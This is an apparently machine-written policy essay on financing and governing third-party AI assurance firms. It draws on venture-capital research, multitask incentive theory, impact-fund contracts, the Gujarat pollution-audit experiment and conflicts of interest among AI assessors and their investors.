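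Evidence that private control improves exits does not show that it also improves assurance, because the "several goals" that reduce a state-owned fund's exits might include safety.

Many public programmes already give private investors a large say. *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors* (Bai, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) covers 755 national programmes in 66 countries that were active between 1995 and 2019. Private investors sat on the investment committee in 35% of them, and 43% required firms to raise matching private money. In an earlier version, Bai and colleagues (2022) estimated that government funding for new ventures was at least half as large as private venture capital.

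Their model shows how a matching requirement can exclude a valuable firm. It assumes that venture investors care only about profit, while the government also counts benefits to everyone else. Venture investors raise a firm's chance of success, so the government may offer them extra shares to take part.

Suppose a testing firm needs £4m and will be worth £20m if it succeeds, and a venture fund's help multiplies its chance of success by 1.2. A fund that only needs to break even will invest alone if the firm's chance without that help is at least 17%. If the government pays half the cost and lets the fund keep all the shares, the fund will accept a chance as low as 8%, and no split of the shares will attract it below that. This threshold doesn't depend on how much harm the firm's tests would prevent. A scheme that requires matching private investment would therefore reject a firm below the threshold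 even if its tests would prevent thousands of injuries, just as it would reject one whose tests would prevent only a few complaints. The government could still fund the firm that would prevent injuries without a private investor.

Public money in this model therefore widens the range of firms that get funded but cannot make private investors choose among them based on safety. The OECD describes a similar pattern in practice. Public venture programmes must earn returns, and private investors almost always match their investments, so the public money tends to go to the sectors that private funds already prefer.

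Bai and colleagues also found that countries filed more American patents after starting such programmes, and most of the increase came about three years later. This is some evidence that the programmes produce new technology, but it does not show whether the technology is safer.

China offers evidence that a government can steer private managers if it sets strict rules. ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, by legal researcher Isabelle Zhang, describes a study of 280 cities over 20 years. City funds must both invest in approved sectors and attract private money. Fund managers have legal protection if an approved investment fails, but face greater risk if they back anything else. Venture capitalists told Zhang they changed their strategies to match, partly to get later funding and easier stock-market listings.

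The number of new firms rose in approved sectors but fell overall. Cities also produced fewer invention patents, which officials examine closely, and more design patents, which they do not. An assurance fund that paid managers by the number of certificates or tests could similarly produce many superficial audits and few that found anything important. Chinese officials have much more power over investors than officials in most countries, so a British or American mandate might have a weaker effect.

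### The case for growth

Growth can improve safety, because a tool does no good until people use it. Promptfoo, a firm less than two years old, says that more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use its tools. A small audit team could not have assessed that many companies in that time.

Suppose each company that uses AI would cause £1m of harm a year. A cheap tool that prevents 5% of the harm at 1,000 companies avoids £50m, while a thorough audit that prevents half the harm at 20 companies avoids £10m. But the audits would avoid more if one of the 20 is an AI developer whose model could cause £1bn of harm. The case for growth is therefore strong for common failures in ordinary businesses and weak for rare, severe failures at a few developers.

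Geoff Ralston of the Safe AI Fund thinks assurance has to make money. Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares AI with air travel and cyber security, where people accept a technology because they trust it. Ralston says investors in safety start-ups "are chasing returns" and that wider use of AI follows as a side effect.

Ralston has a financial interest in this argument, and the comparison with aviation only partly supports it, because regulators can also ground an unsafe aircraft. But Ralston accepts that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the gravest dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control, and that these need public investment. People who worry about growth pressure mostly have those dangers in mind, so they and Ralston disagree less than it first appears.

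Growth can also make a firm less dependent on any one customer. If a testing firm earns half its revenue from one developer, an unwelcome report could ruin it, whereas a firm with 200 customers could publish the same report and survive. Revenue from selling tools to many businesses might also pay for harder tests of a few developers. Investors would allow this only if they thought the harder tests helped sales, for example by building the firm's reputation.

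Governments want growth as well. The OECD lists productivity and jobs among the main reasons for supporting venture capital, although governments increasingly direct some of the money towards aims such as defence and green technology. In Britain, DSIT's assurance roadmap and the Sovereign AI fund similarly emphasise growth. A fund manager who backed a testing firm and then sold it at a high price to the developer it used to test would meet both the investors' target and the government's.

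## Writing safety goals into the terms of public money

A government that takes on some of investors' losses, or gives up some of its own gains, can ask for safety work in return. Such conditions might offset investors' preference for fast growth. But officials can enforce a condition only if somebody can check whether the firm met it, and it is much harder to check whether a test prevented harm than whether the firm ran it.

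### What officials can check

A testing firm's activities are the tests it runs, and its outputs are the flaws it finds. A safety outcome is a change in the harm that an AI system causes or could cause.

Officials can easily check a firm's activities by counting its reports and reading a sample. They can check an output, such as a newly found flaw, if the firm records how it found the flaw, because a second assessor can then try to reproduce it. It is harder to agree on how serious the flaw is. A firm that tests well-built systems will also find fewer flaws than an equally good firm that tests badly built ones. Officials could instead give firms systems with planted flaws and count how many they find, although a firm that recognises the exercise may try harder than usual.

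To measure how much a test improved safety, officials need to know what would have happened without it. For common harms, they can sometimes find out. A bank could use a tested agent with half its customers and an untested one with the rest, then compare the errors. This does not work for rare disasters. Suppose better testing halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Over a venture fund's ten years, the chance of seeing no disaster rises only from 90% to 95%, so ten years without a disaster would give officials almost no evidence that the testing worked.

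### Strong pay for the measurable task

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out how to pay someone when the employer can measure only part of the job. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

In their model, a worker divides time between a task the employer can measure and one it cannot. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for measured performance. The worker will do a certain amount of work for the fixed sum alone and does not mind which task it is. With any positive rate, an hour on the measured task earns extra money for the same effort, so the worker drops the unmeasured task. If the job is worthless without that task, the employer does best to set the rate at zero and pay a fixed wage.

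In a less extreme case, more of one task displaces only some of the other. Leaving out the worker's dislike of risk, the best rate is then:

best rate = value of the measured task − (amount of the unmeasured task displaced × value of the unmeasured task)

Suppose a day of routine certification prevents £1,000 of harm and a day spent looking for severe dangers prevents £3,000. If each extra day of certification displaces half a day of the search, the best rate to pay for certification is £1,000 − £1,500 = −£500 a day, so any payment for it does damage. If it displaces a fifth of a day, the best rate is £400. If certification made the search easier, the best rate would be more than £1,000.

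If a fund's managers receive £10,000 for each system that their firms certify, they can earn more from superficial audits than from thorough ones. In a hypothetical example, a firm has 1,000 working days a year, and one in five of the systems it tests has a serious flaw. A thorough audit takes 20 days and always finds the flaw. A superficial one takes two days and finds it one time in 20. With thorough audits, the firm tests 50 systems, finds ten flaws and certifies the other 40, which earns the managers £0.4m. With superficial audits, it tests 500 systems and certifies 495, including 95 with serious flaws, and the managers earn £4.95m.

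Paying assurance firms for each test, whatever the result, would remove the reward for passing bad systems but would still reward rushing. Paying them for each flaw they find would encourage them to seek out badly built systems and report trivial faults.

Carried interest raises the same problem because it strongly rewards one measurable result, profit. A fixed fee might not work either, because fund managers who could earn more elsewhere may put in little effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to two other methods. An employer can restrict what people do instead of rewarding results, or put measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs. A government could apply the second method by paying one firm by volume for routine checks and another a fixed fee to look for severe dangers.

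### What impact funds put in their contracts

Impact funds, which aim for a social or environmental benefit as well as a profit, have already had to write contracts that cover both goals. *Contracts with (Social) benefits* (Geczy, Jeffers and colleagues, 2021) examines the legal documents of 53 such funds, including 96 contracts with the companies they backed.

| Contract | Term | How common |
|---|---|---|
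| Between the fund and its investors | Consider impact when choosing companies | 77% |
| | Measure social impact | 72% |
| | Use an outside monitor or reporting system | 28% |
| | Have an impact committee | 17% |
| | Tie managers' pay to impact | 9% |
| Between the fund and a company | Veto over departures from the business plan | 43% |
| | Measure the company's social or environmental benefit | 20% |
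| | Keep the company's mission in place after the fund sells | 3% |
| | Tie pay to impact | 2% |

Most of these terms require a process but do not specify a result. The funds' reluctance to pay for impact fits the 1991 theory. The theory also implies that they should have weakened managers' financial rewards, but most kept the usual carried interest. Geczy and colleagues suggest that profit and impact sometimes go together, as at a clean-energy company, and that investors' oversight of the fund can keep managers' attention on impact. They still find it puzzling that the funds did not weaken the financial rewards.

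A firm selling a popular security tool may be like the clean-energy company, since each sale could make someone safer. Commercial and safety goals conflict when a firm finds something its customer wants to keep quiet.

The funds in the study were mostly small and volunteered their contracts, and the company contracts came from only 15 of them. Geczy and colleagues did not observe the funds' social results, so their study cannot show which terms worked.

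### What investors give up

Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021), in *Impact investing*, compared 159 impact funds with 4,500 traditional venture and growth funds started between 1995 and 2014. Impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less, after adjustment for industry, region, starting year and the managers' earlier funds. Only 76 of the impact funds had figures for annual returns. The raw gap is much smaller at the median (6.4% for impact funds and 7.4% for traditional funds) than at the mean, because a few traditional funds from the late 1990s did extraordinarily well.

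Low returns alone don't show that investors were willing to accept them, since they may have expected more. Barber and colleagues therefore looked at which funds investors chose, given the returns they could have predicted at the time. Investors picked impact funds more often than those predictions would justify, as if willing to accept 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year less. £100m invested for six years grows to £150m at 7% a year, compared with £177m at 10%.

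Development organisations, banks, insurers and public pension funds were among the investors most willing to accept lower returns. Investors whose legal duties restrict them from pursuing non-financial goals were less willing. Investors gave up the most return in funds for the environment, poverty, and women or minorities, though the samples were small. None of the study's categories resembles AI safety, so a government would have to find out whether the same investors care as much about it.

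Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau (2022) found in *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds* that impact funds rise and fall less with the stock market than comparable private funds do, so investors should expect a lower return from them. After adjusting for this, impact funds still did worse than the stock market, but no worse than comparable private funds. Lower risk may therefore explain some of the return that impact investors appear to give up.

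Some impact investors are already interested in assurance. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reports that Mike Kubzansky, the outgoing head of the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, was planning a fund for AI assurance and safety technology. Mozilla Ventures, a $35m fund, has backed about 55 companies, including Credo AI and Fiddler AI. These investors might accept strict safety terms for less compensation than an ordinary venture fund would want.

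### A case to test the terms

Suppose a testing company finds that its largest customer's new AI model can reliably help users shut down hospital computer systems. The customer disputes the finding and plans to release the model. The testing company has two months of cash left and is about to raise more.

If the firm says nothing about the danger, the funding round will close and its shares will be worth £40m, but there is a one-in-four chance that its silence will come to light later and make them worthless. If it reports the danger to AISI, the customer will leave, the round will collapse and the shares will be worth £5m. Silence is therefore worth £30m on average to the owners, compared with £5m for reporting.

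A venture fund with public money in it paid £4m for 30% of the company. The fund's stake is worth £9m on average if the company does not report and £1.5m if it does. The company has also received a £2m public grant.

### Rules on who gets the money and how they spend it

An eligibility rule might limit public money to firms that earn most of their revenue from testing systems they did not build. This is easy to check and has little effect on private investors beyond leaving a fund fewer firms to choose from. But a firm can qualify and later change its business, and labels are unreliable. Barber and colleagues gathered 323 possible impact funds from news searches, specialist lists and funds that invested in very poor countries, then rejected 146 because they did not explicitly aim for both profit and social benefit.

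A company with a dangerous finding would meet the eligibility rule whether or not it reported the finding. The rule would help only if it required firms to accept a duty to report such findings as a condition of funding.

Limits on how public money is spent have a different weakness, since money is interchangeable. Suppose the company had planned to spend £1m of its own on tests for severe dangers and receives £2m that it may use only for such tests. It can spend the £2m as promised and move its own £1m to hiring salespeople, so the state pays £2m for £1m of extra testing. Private investors may welcome this, because it frees their money for products that sell.

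A spending limit could help in the hard case if the contract gave the state the results of every test it paid for. AISI would then learn of the danger without the company having to decide anything. A developer could avoid this by refusing access for publicly funded tests or by paying for sensitive tests itself.

### Company form and control over a sale

In Delaware, where many American start-ups register, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. This form seems cheap to adopt, but it is still unusual. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware public benefit corporations between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture capital investments overall.

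Directors of the company in the hard case could report the danger without much fear that shareholders would sue them. But they could stay silent and say that they had balanced the interests, and courts rarely overrule such judgments. Shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose if they own enough shares, but Weiss knows of no reported Delaware case in which they have done so. Directors of ordinary companies already have much of the same protection, because they can argue that safety is good for long-term profits.

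A state veto over sales could prevent deals like OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, in which a developer buys a firm that tests its models. It would also lower the sale price that investors expect. Suppose a developer would pay £60m for a firm and a security company would pay £40m. An investor who wants a stake worth £12m at sale needs 20% of the firm if the developer can buy it, but 30% if the state would block that sale, so the founders would have to give up more shares.

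A developer can also get round a veto on a company's sale by hiring its staff and licensing its technology instead of buying it. Weiss reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft made deals like this with the AI start-ups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection. The veto would need to cover large licences, and even then the staff could resign and join the developer. The veto also has no effect when nobody is trying to buy the company.

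### Carried interest, repayment and caps

A fund could make half of its managers' carried interest depend on safety measures. This would cost private investors little because the managers bear the risk, but good managers might go elsewhere. But in the £100m example fund, managers earn carried interest only in the best outcome, so a condition on their yearly fee would affect them more often.

If the fund measured safety by the number of tests run, the company in the hard case would score better by staying silent, because a company that closes runs no more tests. The fund gains £7.5m on average from silence, and its managers' 20% share of that is £1.5m. A bonus of more than £1.5m for a confirmed report of a serious danger would reverse the managers' incentive. But the founders decide whether to report, so they would need a bonus too, and a much larger one.

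Repayment on breach requires a firm to return public money if it breaks the terms, which deters misuse of grants as long as the firm has something to lose. In the hard case, the company would owe £2m only if its silence came to light, and by then it would have nothing to repay with. Even if the owners had to repay the money personally, a one-in-four chance of losing £2m would cost them £0.5m on average, against a £25m gain from silence. Strict repayment terms also worry private investors, because the state may be repaid before them when a firm fails.

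A cap on returns directly weakens the temptation to stay silent. If the venture fund could earn no more than twice the £4m it invested, silence would be worth £6m to it on average instead of £9m, but reporting would still be worth only £1.5m. To make the fund indifferent between the two, the state would have to cap its return at £2m, half of what it invested, and nobody would invest on those terms.

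Even a loose cap on returns is expensive for investors who depend on a few large successes. If investors in the example fund could get back at most twice their money, their average multiple would fall from 1.33 to 1.17. Over six years, that is a drop in annual return from 4.9% to 2.6%. This loss of 2.3 percentage points is slightly less than the sacrifice Barber and colleagues estimated, so some impact investors might accept it, but most venture funds would not.

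Payout caps can also make investors less willing to support safety work that would raise a company's value on average. Weiss imagines a start-up worth $100m, half of it owned by a shareholder whose payout cannot exceed $50m. A safety feature has an even chance of raising the start-up's value to $120m or lowering it to $90m. On average, an uncapped owner of the other half gains $2.5m, but the capped owner loses $2.5m because they share any loss but not any gain.

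A cap on returns matters little to some investors. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, such as early access to technology. A developer that owned part of a testing firm might value favorable treatment from the firm more than profit on its shares.

### Weiss's case against special structures

Weiss argues that structures like those OpenAI and Anthropic adopted to put the public interest ahead of profit do not reliably protect safety. People who hold formal control may still depend on others for money, computing power or staff. For example, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Investors objected, Microsoft said it would hire him, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. The board reinstated Altman five days after removing him.

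Good intentions do not remove this dependence. In one of Weiss's examples, a start-up's controller cares only about the public. Its product would bring society a benefit of 5, or 15 with an extra safety feature. The investor threatens to cut off funding unless the start-up releases the product immediately, without the feature. The controller agrees, because a benefit of 5 is better than none. The directors of the testing company might likewise stay silent about one danger so that the company survives to find others.

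Weiss adds that outsiders usually understand a technology less well than its founders, so they may block safe products or miss dangerous ones. Unusual structures also deter investors and staff, and only a famous start-up can withstand that.

The best reply is that public money can change the conditions this argument depends on. Weiss accepts that outside control works better when a start-up relies less on investors, when the controllers are very competent or when outsiders can easily understand the technology. A testing firm needs far less capital than a developer of advanced models, so a government could afford to replace the money of an investor who walked away. Weiss also doubts that every AI start-up should adopt these structures, a much broader proposal than attaching them to grants for a few evaluators. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss acknowledges that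 other ways of dividing control and profits might work better.

A firm can also resist pressure from investors by accepting a binding rule that stops it from yielding. If such a rule prevented the start-up in Weiss's example from releasing the product without the safety feature, the investor's threat would achieve nothing. The investor would have to choose between a somewhat less profitable product and no product, and would probably keep funding the firm if the safer version still made money. Weiss objects that controllers who refuse every risk would also harm society, but a rule can be narrow. For example, it could require a testing firm to report serious dangers and leave its other decisions alone.

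### A duty to report and money to survive it

A funding contract could require a firm to tell AISI about a serious danger within a few days, and cover a year of its running costs if it lost customers as a result. Suppose the firm's directors care about safety, and value the harm avoided by reporting at 30 and the harm its future tests would avoid at 50. If the firm has a 10% chance of surviving after it reports, reporting is worth 35 to them, while staying silent and remaining in business is worth 50. If the promised payment raises the chance of survival to 60%, reporting is worth 60.

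Directors who care only about the share price would need a stronger incentive to report. Even if the promise preserved half the company's value, reporting would bring the owners £20m, compared with £30m for staying silent. So the duty to report would have to carry a personal penalty, such as a ban on running any publicly funded firm.

The cost to private investors depends on how often firms must make such reports. Suppose a firm has a one-in-20 chance each year of finding a danger like this. If reporting cut its value from £40m to £5m, investors would lose about 4.4% a year on average, compared with owning a firm that never reported or got caught. If the state's promise preserved half the firm's value, they would lose 2.5% a year, the lower end of the range that Barber and colleagues estimated for impact funds.

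With 20 firms in the scheme, the state would expect about one claim a year. At £3m a claim, Britain's £11m innovation fund would have covered less than four years of claims. A failing firm might exaggerate a danger to get the money, so a second assessor would have to reproduce the finding before the state paid in full. That could take more than two months, and the company in the example has two months' cash left, so a small advance would help it wait.

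Developers could avoid the arrangement by hiring evaluators that take no public money. A government could prevent this only by legally imposing the same duty on every evaluator.

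## Who pays the assessor, and the state as investor and overseer

The testing company in the last example gained from staying silent because its largest customer was the developer whose model it had tested. The company provided third-party assurance, but it was not independent. An assessor is independent if neither it nor its owners would gain or lose from what it reported.

Independence can fail in three main ways. A developer may pay for its own assessment and be free to hire someone else next time. An investor may own part of both the assessor and the developer. A government may own shares in AI firms that it regulates. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds personal conflicts of interest, such as assessors who used to work for an AI company and still hold shares they cannot yet sell.

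### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when customers pay their assessors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the factory's wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

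The rules required auditors to hold technical degrees and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

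Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
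- A central pool, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

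Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it. The standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |
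| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and re-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new system applied, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

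About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

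The finding on pollution is less certain than the one on honest reporting, because it partly depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Linking pay to accuracy seems to have helped, because auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution when the bonus began. The experiment lasted only two years, and the people who did the re-checks might have started colluding with the auditors had it run longer.

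### Why the changes work better together

Suppose an AI testing firm makes £0.5m a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. An honest report would end the contract and cost the firm £2m. If a second assessor re-checks one report in five and always catches a false one, the firm will report honestly only if the penalty for lying is more than £10m. If the re-check catches only half of false reports, the penalty has to be more than £20m, which could be more than the firm is worth.

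If an outside body assigns the work and pays for it, the firm no longer loses £2m by reporting honestly, so a much smaller penalty is enough to deter false reports. But the outside body still needs to re-check the work, since an assessor with guaranteed pay could take the money and do no testing, or accept a bribe from the developer.

### What carries over to AI, and what does not

The same conflict of interest applies to AI assurance. Duflo and colleagues believe it exists in every third-party audit market, and in every such market they knew of, the audited company hired the auditor.

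Re-checking carries over to AI much less well. Colleges could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, then compare both readings with a legal limit. An AI model has no comparable fixed point to measure. The developer may have updated it since the first test, it may answer the same question differently each time, and for many dangers nobody has agreed on a limit.

A second assessor can still re-check some results if the developer keeps a copy of the exact version tested and the first assessor records its questions and settings. The second assessor can then run the same tests many times and compare the averages. That would catch an assessor who made up results or skipped the tests, which seems to have been the main problem in Gujarat. It would not catch one who chose easy tests to please the developer, for example by running 500 harmless tests correctly and leaving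 out the one that would have found a serious danger.

The accuracy bonus could make this worse. Paying assessors to match a second assessor's results would encourage them to run standard tests that give consistent results and avoid open-ended searches for new dangers, where two good assessors may find different things. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which strong pay for a measurable task draws effort away from one that can't be measured.

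Random assignment would also be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 34 to 42 audit firms worked in each year of the experiment. Only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. If three firms can do the work, a developer has a one-in-three chance of getting the one it would have chosen. A new assessor may also need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping auditors in place for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

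Honest reports also need consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution because the regulator could close them. A developer may face no penalty for ignoring an honest but unwelcome report.

### Companies that choose their own auditors

Under the White House Accord, the six companies that promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026 choose and pay those auditors themselves. The Accord does not say that the government will select or approve the auditors, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also sets no common testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together, Kumari notes in *US AI accord*.

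The Accord therefore has none of the four changes made in Gujarat. It does require auditors to report to an independent committee of the board, which may be less eager than the managers to launch a product. But National Law Review points out that the Accord does not specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

The companies' size may help a little. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors' reputations to matter more in markets with few firms, and they found some sign that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. They add that even concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without a regulator.

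Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who may assess a model, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might help design a developer's safety controls and then judge them, or agree to test so little that a good result means almost nothing.

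Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman already sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain from rules that shut out unaccredited firms. The criticism may still be right, and *National Law Review* lists the same gaps.

Evidence from Gujarat suggests most of these remedies would be too weak. Gujarat's old system already had similar rules, and auditors still misreported 29% of readings. The most promising item on Desai's list is independent review of assessors' work, provided the reviewers repeat some of the tests instead of only reading the paperwork. Desai does not propose changing who hires and pays the assessor, the change that would most affect Schellman's own business.

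In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor similarly argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such undercutting happened in Gujarat, where the going price was too low to pay for a proper audit.

### Investors with links to AI developers

An assessor can have a conflict of interest even if it takes no money from the developer. Suppose a venture fund owns 10% of a testing firm worth £40m and 0.5% of an AI developer worth £200bn. Those stakes are worth £4m and £1bn. If a critical report cut the developer's value by 1%, the fund would lose £10m, more than its entire stake in the testing firm.

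The Anthology Fund is an example of such links. Anthropic said in its announcement that the venture firm Menlo Ventures was financing the fund, although ITPro's headline, *Anthropic just launched a $100 million investment fund for AI startups*, suggests that the money came from Anthropic. Anthropic offered the start-ups access to its products and research, and $25,000 each in free credits. "Trust and safety tooling" was one of the fund's five target areas.

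The link is still close. ITPro describes Menlo as one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025) says the fund makes some investments in "companies with strategic benefit to Anthropic". By October 2025 the fund had backed more than 45 companies, according to the *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (2025).

Menlo, a large investor in Anthropic, owns part of Goodfire, which makes tools for examining what happens inside AI models. Goodfire is also one of the four evaluators that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced in November 2026. Menlo could gain if Goodfire were harsh on OpenAI, and lose if Goodfire assessed Anthropic and were harsh on it. There is no sign that Menlo has tried to influence Goodfire's findings, but OpenAI's customers might want to know about the stake.

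The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, has several links to developers. AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the company's investors. Nat Friedman's fund NFDG led the round. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, reported that Friedman had recently joined Meta and that Meta was reportedly buying a large stake in the fund. That purchase could make Meta an indirect shareholder in AIUC. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic.

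These links matter less than they would for a firm that tests Anthropic's or Meta's models before release, because AIUC mainly assesses agents that other companies build. But many of those companies build on a large developer's model, and AIUC's standard could make some models look safer than others. Insurance does give AIUC a reason to be strict, since it may have to pay claims if it passes a bad system.

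A government that shares a fund's losses could attach conditions to the deal. For example, it could require a testing firm to publish its investors' stakes in AI developers, and to turn down work on any developer in which an investor on the firm's board holds shares. The second rule would exclude many of the investors who know the field best. Disclosure is less restrictive, but it leaves customers to work out how much a link matters, and they already find it hard to judge assessors.

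### Other ways to pay for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a shared fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. It would work as follows:

1. Each large developer pays in a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. That came to about $10m to $50m per company in 2025.
2. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This also reduces the risk of breaking competition law when rivals pool their money.
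3. The non-profit sets minimum requirements for assessors and approves testing methods.
4. It assigns and pays assessors, and moves them to a different developer after a set period.
5. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

Six companies paying these amounts would provide $60m to $300m a year, a useful sum, though Anthropic alone plans to spend about $200m a year on outside evaluators who work inside the company.

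The main objection is that companies could leave, so if one developer provided a quarter of the money, the non-profit would have a reason to avoid upsetting it, much as a single assessor does now. Developers would also still control access to their models. Koivula and Tlaie compare their plan to Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when business owners set up a boiler inspection association after an explosion at a brewery. But boiler owners had a strong reason to want honest inspections because an explosion would destroy their own buildings, while much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people other than its developer.

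A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving. The United States uses one to help fund oversight of financial audits. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under a new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates the auditors and sets fines. Listed companies must help pay for it through a yearly fee based on their stock-market value.

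For AI, a law would first require developers above a certain size to pay a fee. A new body would then license assessors, repeat a sample of their tests, and fine or revoke the licences of those who filed false reports. If six developers each spent £20m a year on assessments, repeating a fifth of the work at the same cost would add £24m to the £120m total.

The weakness of the American model is that each company still chooses and pays its auditor, because the levy pays only for the overseer. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. A levy could also pay for the assessments, as the central pool did in Gujarat. This would remove more of the conflict of interest, but one body would decide what every assessor was paid to look for, and could miss the same danger at every developer.

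A full levy would also change which investors found assurance firms attractive. An approved firm could expect steady work without having to please customers, but it could not grow quickly by winning more of them. That would suit a lender better than a venture fund. Payment at a fair rate did attract assessors in Gujarat, where more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed.

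The remaining option is for the state to pay out of taxes. A government agency would choose the assessor, set the questions and receive the results, or do the work itself, as AISI does. The assessor would then not depend on developers for income. However, taxpayers would cover a cost that developers create, and ministers could cut the budget when testing became inconvenient. LawZero, which two governments fund, depends on politicians in the same way. Developers could also refuse access unless the law required them to grant it.

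| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays for the assessment | Who could stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Pooled fund | A non-profit | Developers, through the fund | Any large contributor, in part |
| Levy on the American model | The developer | The developer | The developer, though not for the overseer |
| Levy that also pays for assessments | A public or non-profit body | Developers, through the levy | The legislature |
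| Direct state funding | A government agency | Taxpayers | Ministers or the legislature |

### A state that owns shares in AI firms

Paying assessors with state money instead of developers' money makes them more independent only if the state has no stake in the result. Investing in AI's *Should The Government Take Stakes In Frontier Labs?* discusses a Trump administration idea for the government to take shares in leading AI companies in return for benefits such as federal land and faster energy permits. It warns that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial reason not to require expensive tests before a new model's release. The incentive is real, although the source is a blog post, based partly on analysis by Google's Gemini, that cites no case in which this has happened.

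Suppose a state owns 5% of a developer worth £500bn, and a compulsory test would delay a model and cut the developer's value by 4%. The state's shares would lose £1bn, far more than the £120m that the British government added to AISI's budget in October.

Even without shares, a state has a similar interest because it taxes profits. If the tax rate is 25%, a change that costs shareholders £20bn could cost the state almost £7bn in tax. The conflict is therefore less new than critics suggest. But if customers move to a rival that pays tax in the same country, the state recovers the tax and still loses money on its shares, so owning part of one company gives it a reason to favour that company over its competitors.

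The case for state ownership is that the public already supplies much of the infrastructure, research money and early contracts that AI companies rely on, so it should share in the profits. The blog post suggests that the state could be a passive investor, collecting returns without helping to run the company. This would stop officials from using their votes to speed up a launch, but the state would still lose money when a safety rule lowered the share price.

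Britain's stakes are so small that the Treasury would lose little if one of Sovereign AI's companies failed. The pressure is more likely to be political, since ministers have publicised many of these investments and would be embarrassed if their own rules caused one to fail. In South Korea, ordinary savers have bought into the state's growth fund, so strict rules for AI companies could also cost voters money.

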